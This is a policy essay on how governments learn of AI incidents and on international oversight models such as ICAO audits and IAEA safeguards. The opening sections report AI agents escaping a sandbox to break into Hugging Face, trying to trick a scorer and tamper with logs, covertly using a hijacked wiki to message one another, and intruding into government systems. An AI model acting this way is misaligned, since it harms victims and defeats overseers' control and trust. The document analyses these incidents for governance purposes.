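The investigators had access that no reporting law would have given them, but OpenAI had invited them and could redact their report. They wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

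### Who learned of it, and under what duty

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the breach on 16 July without identifying OpenAI as the source. OpenAI's report states that the company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the breach on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and informed the public on 21 July. The order of events was still in dispute four months later, because the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

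OpenAI also contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* does not identify them. The clearest example of a foreign authority that heard early is the European Commission, whose officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of recent incidents before going public, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. (Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests.) If those incidents included the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission must have heard about it by 21 July, well within the code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach.

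Neither side has made clear whether this was a legal duty or a courtesy. The officials spoke of bilateral contact and said they might follow up "more formally", which suggests that they had not yet opened a formal procedure. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and ties the duty to report serious incidents to market access. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident to the EU, because it involved a research model that the company never meant to sell.

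But the duty may still have applied. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and if it was already on sale in the EU, the duty covered at least that model. The Act's preamble also treats a provider's purely internal models as outside the market only if, among other conditions, they do not affect people's rights. A model involved in a break-in that exposes customers' data might not meet that condition. The Commission would still have to show that the harm was serious, so OpenAI would have a reasonable defence.

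In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's first test of how far its powers go. By late November the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It was assessing their replies in early December, and Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

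California's law gave its officials an even weaker claim. Arnold and Llerena worked through the definition in July and concluded that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report. They reasoned that only the deception category could apply, because nobody was physically injured and the financial loss was limited. The agents had escaped OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have used every means available without hiding anything. The exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply, because the evaluation measured hacking skill and was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is difficult to infer from a break-in that did little damage. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, stated flatly that the law excludes this kind of evaluation, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the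 deception itself.

The investigators' later findings strengthen the deception argument, since trying to trick a scorer and tamper with logs goes beyond resourcefulness. But the investigators published on 26 August, and if OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, it would have had to report it by 4 August. Arnold and Llerena had already identified the flaw in the law that a company may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether it must report it, even though reports are supposed to help officials decide what needs investigating.

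### Incidents without obvious harm

Another OpenAI case shows a similar gap in the EU's rules. During the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts in two months. The company confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers had found it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company later filed an incident report with the Commission, but that a spokesperson would not say when. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied.

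OpenAI filed no formal report of the so-called RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. A company and its regulator can therefore be in regular contact without either being certain that the company has met its obligations.

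OpenAI agrees that the present arrangements are inadequate. In September it said it was "past time" to define when and how companies share misalignment incidents, and that it was working on a framework and talking to dozens of regulators around the world, Gizmodo reports. A common standard would make reports easier to compare. But if companies write it themselves, they will also decide which incidents are too minor to report, and they might leave out incidents like the wiki case.

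### The California lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community. Its title page does not cite SB 53, the law California had passed specifically for frontier developers.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also lists later discoveries, including intrusions into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

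According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California learned the higher number from an investigation that it announced in September and followed with a subpoena at the end of that month, rather than from the reports that SB 53 requires. Bonta alleges that OpenAI still refused to give details of all the incidents and supplied mostly public material and redacted messages.

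OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. OpenAI's objection to being singled out is partly right, because METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and a company that admits its failures gets more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. If California punishes only the company that disclosed the most, others will learn to disclose less. But this risk would not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public or withheld details it had to provide, and no court has yet ruled on those claims.

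The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, but a binding order would probably matter more than the fine.

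On 3 August, 15 US states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The day after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar had called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, mandatory independent testing and international cooperation.

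### What other countries can find out

Australia's experience shows what happens to a country outside these arrangements. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public health spending got into an Australian government healthcare platform and opened files that were not public. OpenAI says it became aware of this in August. It told Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, by writing to a generic public e-mail address instead of the official channel for cybersecurity reports. Hall reports in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in New York and promised "legal consequences" without specifying them.

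Albanese said that the agent had exposed no personal information. But even if the harm had been much worse, none of the four sets of rules would have entitled Australia to an earlier warning, because each directs reports to authorities in its own territory. A developer that caused a death in Australia might have to tell California within 24 hours but have no duty under that law to tell the Australian government.

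Reports reach others only if the first recipient passes them on. The EU has the clearest legal route for this. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena recommend that Washington use this provision, but sharing is optional, so a country with an agreement could still receive no reports.

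California can share incident reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the recipients. Reports on internal use are even harder to share, though they are among the most likely to contain an early warning. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing because a state agency has little power to deal with national security threats. But wider sharing would increase the risk of espionage, which a confidentiality agreement reduces but does not remove.

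China's rules likewise direct reports to Chinese authorities. Suppose a Chinese developer's unreleased agents broke into a Chinese company's network. If the incident was serious enough, the victim would have to inform officials within hours. Other governments would probably learn of it only if Beijing told them or their own intelligence services found out. An alert channel between the United States and China would help those two governments but not necessarily anyone else.

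A government has more influence over foreign developers if its market is large. OpenAI had good reason to brief Brussels early, because it sells in the EU and will need to keep doing so. Smaller countries could pass similar laws, but a developer might withdraw a product rather than answer to dozens of regulators with different forms and deadlines. These countries could save effort by recognising one another's regulators, if they trusted those regulators.

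Even a government that receives every report the laws require will not see some activity. The EU's duty may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and the state laws do not cover most failures that injure nobody. Companies also cannot report what they have not noticed. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, KQED noted, and the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not prove that their models had behaved better.

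Arnold and Llerena propose to base reporting on how much the government would learn from an incident. Companies would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capability, and security failures, even if no one had been harmed. They could send a short notice first and the details after they had dealt with the emergency. They would report less urgent matters at regular intervals, which would reduce the temptation to rush an assessment before a product launch. Regulators could adjust the list of reportable incidents as they learned more and demand further information when needed.

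With these changes, the law would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, at a modest cost to a company of OpenAI's size. They would also produce many more reports, and an enforcement unit of 36 people could struggle to read them all properly. Arnold and Llerena accept that governments would need more staff and some help from outside auditors. Other countries would benefit only if the law also required somebody to warn them. Even then, Australia would have had to wait until August for OpenAI to notice what its agent had done in June.

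## An organisation that certifies countries: the aviation model

Countries can safely rely on one another's AI regulators only if somebody checks that the regulators do their jobs. In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits the government bodies that oversee airlines, airports and pilots. Several large countries restrict airlines from countries with inadequate oversight. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar arrangement for AI.

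Under their plan, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum safety standards and certify the countries whose regulators enforced them, an approach the proposal calls jurisdictional certification. It would not certify companies or models. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones and could also deny them chips. Unlike Karnofsky's similarly named International AI Agency, the IAIO would deal mainly with governments and leave them to regulate developers.

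The plan leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues wanted to start with civilian AI because private companies were building most of the leading models, and because arms control is slow and often fails. They put US government investment in AI in 2022 at about $3 billion and investment by US companies at about $47 billion. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would have to follow the rules but would also benefit if they were the same everywhere.

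### Who licenses, inspects and punishes

The scheme would work like this:

1. The IAIO writes minimum standards with help from national regulators, companies and academics.
2. Each country turns the standards into law, and its own regulator licenses large models, the companies that train them, and data centres.
3. The national regulator inspects the licence holders, and the country's own authorities punish those that break the rules. A country that cannot afford inspectors can ask the IAIO to inspect for it, but it must still do the punishing.
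4. The IAIO audits each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, then grants, refuses or withdraws the certificate.
5. The other certified countries punish a country that fails by banning imports that depend on its AI and, if they choose, by refusing to sell it chips and models.

A developer would need a licence for each model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The proposed threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer would describe the data, training method and hardware in advance, and it or an outside party would assess the risks. After release, the regulator would control access to the model and require protection against copying of its weights. The developer would also need a licence for itself, which would depend on its security and past conduct.

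Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence. They would have to account for the chips they bought, turn away unlicensed developers, and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes. The duty to report high-risk use is the closest the scheme comes to monitoring deployment.

Leaving inspections to national regulators protects commercial and state secrets. The US and Chinese governments are unlikely to let an international body study how their countries' best models work. Trager and colleagues describe the national regulator as a "firewall" between the companies and the IAIO. But the IAIO would then learn about the most advanced companies mainly from governments that want those companies to succeed.

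Secrets could still leak through the standards. Suppose a company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute. Its next dangerous model might take only 5 × 10²³ FLOP, below the licensing threshold. The company's government would then face the same dilemma as Magma with its bank-hacking model. Explaining why the IAIO should lower the threshold would reveal the discovery to rivals, but Trager and colleagues accept that giving no reasons would persuade fewer people.

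The scheme also tries to solve a common problem with international penalties, that each country would like another to bear the cost of imposing them. The IAIO could make the trade bans a condition of certification. A country that wanted to keep trading with an offender would then have to change its own law and risk its own certificate. Some shipping rules already work this way. But governments would find such a strict agreement harder to accept.

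### What the aviation audits have changed

From 2022 to 2024, ICAO's auditors worked from a list of 790 standard questions about a country's laws, staff, inspections and penalties. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the agency has audited 187 of its 193 members since 1999. The average score of the 159 countries in its ten-year comparison rose from about 62% in 2014 to about 69% in 2024.

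The details are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to change enforcement:

| Part of the audit | Average score in 2014 | Average score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Inspection and surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Governments progressed much faster in writing rules and training staff than in enforcing those rules. About 40% still had no working procedure for imposing gradually tougher penalties on airlines that failed to correct problems. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* lists staffing, inspections and the resolution of safety problems as the greatest weaknesses in 2025 too.

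In repeat audits, the country's score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO interprets these figures as a positive effect of its audits, but many scores fell and there is no comparison group of unaudited countries. ICAO also credits the programme with part of the long fall in fatal accidents, along with better technology and other safety measures.

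ICAO cannot ground airlines, so the pressure to meet its standards comes from its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a country's oversight meets those standards, and does not assess individual airlines, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. A country that passes is rated Category 1, and one that fails is rated Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start new services to the United States, expand existing ones or sell seats under a US airline's flight code, according to FAA. These restrictions apply even to well-run airlines, which gives them a reason to demand a better regulator.

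Several governments have improved their oversight after a downgrade. The United States downgraded Israel, a close ally, in 2008 and restored its rating in 2012, as Claims Journal (2012) reported. Malaysia lost its top rating in November 2019 and regained it after the FAA reviewed its progress. The FAA downgraded Thailand in 2015, partly for a shortage of technical officers, and did not restore its rating until April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).

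The penalty is weaker where a country has little trade to lose. When the FAA downgraded Pakistan, no airline was operating scheduled flights between Pakistan and the United States. A rating can also stay low. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2 in April 2025. And a country can improve without losing its access to the US market. Nigeria's ICAO score rose from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026, after it worked through the faults auditors had found, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*.

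### Money laundering and the evidence from treaties

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded, applies a similar method to banking. It has 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, and it puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list. A listing damages a country's reputation with foreign banks and investors, even though the FATF cannot fine anyone.

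Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They also acknowledge that money laundering is hard to measure, so researchers still disagree about how well the system works. Because a government can pass every recommended law and still prosecute no one, the FATF also judges countries on 11 practical outcomes. The IAIO would probably do something similar.

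The best general evidence for linking safety rules to trade is a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which the proposal cites. They found that international treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, but that those with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This supports the choice of penalty but does not show that the penalty would work on AI, which is much harder than an airliner to stop at a border.

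### A country loses its certificate

Suppose a mid-sized country called Calder holds an IAIO certificate. Its main AI company earns $1 billion a year, $800 million of it in other certified countries. Calder has copied the IAIO's standards into its law word for word, but its regulator employs six people and has never fined anyone. Auditors find that a data centre has rented 5,000 chips to an unlicensed developer, and that the regulator knew about it and did nothing.

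A simple average might hide Calder's weak enforcement. Suppose the audit has 100 questions, 60 on laws and staff training and 40 on inspections and penalties. Calder passes all 60 questions on laws and training but only 15 of the 40 on inspections and penalties, so it scores 75%, which is above the world average in aviation. The IAIO would need a separate pass mark for enforcement. ICAO now calculates a separate score for licensing, inspections and the resolution of problems, though it doesn't use the score to ban anyone.

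The IAIO withdraws the certificate, and the other members stop buying Calder's AI products. Even if strict enforcement would cost Calder $400 million a year, mostly in lost data-centre business, that is much less than the $800 million in sales it would lose without the certificate. The AI company lobbies for more inspectors, the government hires them, and Calder eventually gets its certificate back. The IAIO can help if Calder needs outside support, as ICAO did in Kyrgyzstan. After a 2016 audit there, ICAO and experts from four countries trained local staff to fix a serious safety problem.

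The scheme handles this kind of case best, because Calder depends on foreign customers and broke the rules through neglect rather than defiance. Certification would also make it harder for a careless developer to move to the country with the weakest regulator. This matters because a standard that binds only the home countries of today's leading companies gives developers a reason to leave.

But the penalty would come late, and by then the unlicensed developer may already have finished its model and copied the weights to another country. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so many more places could run the model than could have built it. Losing its certificate would give Calder a strong reason to prevent another case, but it would not stop this model from being used.

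Audits are also infrequent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and related checks in 2025, and seven postponements. At that rate, ICAO would need almost ten years to visit each of its members once. The same checks identified 2,862 faults, while ICAO closed only 985. An AI regulator could become useless within months if its best staff left for industry, so the IAIO would need continuous information between audits.

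Import bans would also be hard to enforce. Airport staff can see which airline has landed, but a customs officer cannot tell whether a carmaker used a Calder model to design its brakes. The proposal would cover goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from uncertified countries, which could eventually mean almost everything. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that controls designed for physical goods would have to change to handle software. A ban on buying Calder's models directly would be much easier to enforce, but it would not affect a model that a company used only in-house.

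Withholding chips would put pressure on in-house projects too, though mainly on future ones, because Calder would keep the chips it already had. Calder could also get round the ban. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls alone cannot confirm who ends up using a chip, detect resale through another country, or stop a banned customer from renting the same computing power online. Data centres in the certified countries would have to turn away customers from Calder, including those who used a front company.

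Calder's government could also move the unlicensed project into its defence ministry, where the scheme would no longer apply. Any agreement limited to civilian AI has this weakness, which matters more as AI becomes more useful to armies. Countries would need some way to challenge a suspicious reclassification from civilian to military without inspecting one another's military secrets.

### If a leading AI power stays out

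Now suppose that a leading AI power refuses to join, and that $500 million of the Calder company's $800 million in foreign sales comes from there. Losing the certificate would cost Calder at most $300 million a year, less than the $400 million cost of strict enforcement. Calder would be better off without the certificate, especially if the outside power also sold it chips. Other countries would make the same calculation, and each departure would lower the cost of the next. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

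The bans would be even harder to use against the leading power. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to give up American models that their companies, hospitals and governments use every day. They would also have few chips to withhold, because American companies design most of the best ones. If China stayed out, it would still have its own developers and a huge home market.

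According to the proposal, private investment in AI in 2022 was about $47 billion in the United States, $13 billion in China, and less than $5 billion in any other country. These figures are old, but Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) still describes advanced chips and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in those two countries.

The biggest difference from aviation is the role of the United States. It enforces ICAO's standards because foreign airlines want to enter its large market and because it shares other powers' interest in preventing plane crashes. In AI, it would be one of the two countries whose own compliance mattered most. Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers' interests diverge more in AI regulation than in aviation or nuclear power. They see some common ground, since none of these powers wants a global catastrophe or wants small groups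 to acquire dangerous models.

They suggest several ways to keep the leading countries in. The IAIO could reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, or give them more votes. It could be an independent nonprofit if the UN was too divided to run it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and use their combined trade to draw others in.

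A group without the United States or China could still have some influence. After the EU adopted strict privacy rules in 2016, large American technology companies followed them to keep their European customers, and the rules influenced companies or governments in at least 120 countries. The EU and its partners could likewise require any model sold in their markets to meet a common standard. But this would regulate products one at a time, and it would not examine the American or Chinese regulator or cover models that companies use only internally.

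### What exists in late 2026

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of the new regime within six months of a global summit. Three years later, governments have built several institutions that could support such a regime, but none that certifies countries.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 170 countries and over 4,200 people took part, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report there. The report warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.

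The panel could help governments agree on what the risks are, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. Trager and colleagues regard such a body as a useful addition to the IAIO because its findings could inform minimum standards. But a scientific panel does not inspect regulators, and a two-day dialogue is not binding. At the UN, only the United States pushed back against calls for cooperation on AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*. White House official Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported a global framework.

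China has also founded an AI organisation that it had earlier proposed. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes its aim as making AI beneficial, safe and fair. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. WAICO is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

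WAICO could become a place where developing countries get help to build AI regulators, one of the jobs Trager and colleagues gave the IAIO. At the conference where WAICO began, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. But an organisation led by China would struggle to persuade the US government that it could judge American and Chinese regulators by the same standard. If rival groups issued their own certificates, a country that lost one might apply for the other. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gives little reason to expect the two sides to merge their efforts, although the two governments also talk directly.

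The AI institutes that several governments have set up to test advanced models come closest to doing the technical work. They formed an international network in November 2024. For its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The institutes wanted to learn how to test together, and the exercise did not decide whether Meta could release anything.

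In 2024 the American and British institutes ran a test that was more relevant to safety licensing, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites. They examined OpenAI's o1 model before its full release and reported that it solved some code-breaking problems that the comparison models could not, but otherwise performed much like the best of them.

These exercises show that government scientists from different countries can examine the same model, which a common standard would require. But the British institute, as Ansari notes, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. It has no legal right to test them, so a developer could refuse. The institutes also do not judge how well another country enforces its rules, which would be an IAIO auditor's main task.

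### Whether tests can support a standard

Even willing countries would need to know which tests a model should have to pass. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that nobody can reliably predict some capabilities of advanced AI, because the systems are too complex for people to understand fully and parts that seem safe separately can behave unexpectedly together. Yampolskiy thinks that using other AI systems as monitors would not solve the problem. If this is right, a country could apply every IAIO standard faithfully and still license a model with a dangerous ability that no test covered.

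Yampolskiy's argument depends partly on a very demanding definition, under which a system is highly monitorable only if an observer can accurately predict its potential advanced capabilities for every possible input. Aviation standards are useful even though no regulator can foresee every way a plane might fail. Yampolskiy also concedes that general trends in capability are predictable and that some specific abilities may be too.

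Trager and colleagues had already cited a reply: work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, which suggests that some apparently sudden jumps in ability result from how researchers measure it. A test might ask a model for ten-digit answers and give no credit unless every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get about 11% of the answers completely right. At 90% per digit it will get 35%, and at 99% it will get 90%. The score seems to jump, but a tester who counted correct digits would have seen steady progress.

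This reply weakens the claim that new abilities are unpredictable by nature, but it helps a regulator only if someone has already thought of the right measure. Counting the correct digits in a sum is much easier than working out which small, measurable skills add up to the ability to run a cyberattack or deceive an inspector. Aviation authorities learned what to measure from decades of accidents, but the first serious AI accident might be the catastrophe the standard was meant to prevent.

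In the same paper, Yampolskiy calls inspections, shared information and regular updates to monitoring methods essential for checking AI treaties, and does not conclude that countries should give up on agreements. The IAIO could therefore reasonably require tests, treat a pass as limited evidence, and add the monitoring after release that Stein and Dunlop recommend. If a regulator then found a danger that the tests had missed, it could order the developer to withdraw the model, but this would work only if nobody else had the weights.

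## Nuclear inspections as a working example

An aviation auditor judges whether a government supervises its airlines properly. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also check the hazardous material directly, by measuring a country's uranium and plutonium. For this reason, people who want an international body to inspect AI usually use the IAEA as their model. Its long record shows that inspectors can find a lot, but that sometimes little is done about what they find.

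### How the IAEA keeps track of nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five members keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All other members promise not to acquire any, and must accept the IAEA's checks on their nuclear material, known as safeguards. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA. The checks work like this:

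1. The state declares its nuclear facilities and the material in each, and reports later changes.
2. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and taking samples.
3. Between visits, seals reveal whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it.
4. Each year, the agency draws a conclusion about whether the state's material has stayed in peaceful use.
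5. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board, on which 35 countries sit, reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Because uranium and plutonium do not vanish, a plant's opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal its closing stock. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, it should end with 520 kg, and inspectors will want an explanation if they find only 490 kg. Measurement error limits this accounting. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for several bombs, so the agency also needs its seals and cameras.

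The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one nuclear explosive. Its target for detecting a diversion depends on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon:

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month if separated, three months if in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if fresh, three months if irradiated |
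| Low-enriched uranium (less than 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share of the material. Some weapons specialists have long argued that a skilled designer would need much less than these amounts.

The system is cheap for what it covers. In the early 2020s, the agency had a regular safeguards budget of roughly €150 million a year and fewer than 300 inspectors. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It reached conclusions for 175 of 190 states. The other 15 had an outdated type of agreement that exempts countries with little nuclear material from most checks.

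### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the NPT. Inspectors regularly verified the declared reactor fuel at its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, and found nothing wrong with it. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers.

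After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also started a crash plan to extract bomb material from the declared fuel. That would have left a shortfall for inspectors to find at their next visit. The secret enrichment programme left no shortfall, because its uranium had never been in the accounts. The old safeguards therefore protected declared material well but were almost useless for finding an undeclared programme.

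In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol to strengthen its inspections. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and relevant research, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium. But the protocol is voluntary, and although roughly 140 states have brought it into force, some of the most worrying states have not.

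The agency also depends on outside help to find undeclared sites. In 2002, for example, an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem with undeclared data centres. Even perfect records from declared sites would not reveal them, so the inspectorate would need satellite images, chip sales records, whistleblowers and probably national intelligence.

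### North Korea's withdrawal

In North Korea, the inspectors did detect the problem. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and might have more than it declared. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993, and the Council only urged it to reconsider.

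A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production under IAEA monitoring. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows members to leave with three months' notice. The Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors last worked there in 2009, but the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return among the agency's priorities.

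Detection gave other governments more than a decade's warning before the test, but they could not agree on a response that stopped it. A similar exit clause would be an even more serious weakness in an AI agreement, because a country could build up its chips and expertise while complying, then leave and put the chips to a different use the same day.

### Iran loses its inspectors

Inspectors took years to reconstruct Iran's past nuclear work. The IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and it could not determine whether the material used there was still outside safeguards. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

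Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. That day, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. No inspector has ever seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months after the bombing began, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, what state it was in, or whether it held nuclear material.

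The agency also lost track of Iran's most sensitive material, uranium enriched to up to 60%. The IAEA estimated the stock at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 but can no longer establish its size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, so the stock could amount to more than ten significant quantities. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aimed to detect the loss of even one within a month.

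Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). That November, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors were back at many undamaged facilities. But in the months before the board's September 2026 meeting, Iran did not let them into any facilities. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in the following quarter they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

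Iran argues that its alleged breach results from the attacks. Its ambassador to the IAEA called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", while the Western powers say the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, found no technical obstacle. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which came before them and concerned questions that had been open for more than six years. But Iran's anger reflects a problem for any inspection system. A government that declares a facility also reveals the site's location to its enemies, so a country that feared an attack on its data centres might prefer to keep some of them secret.

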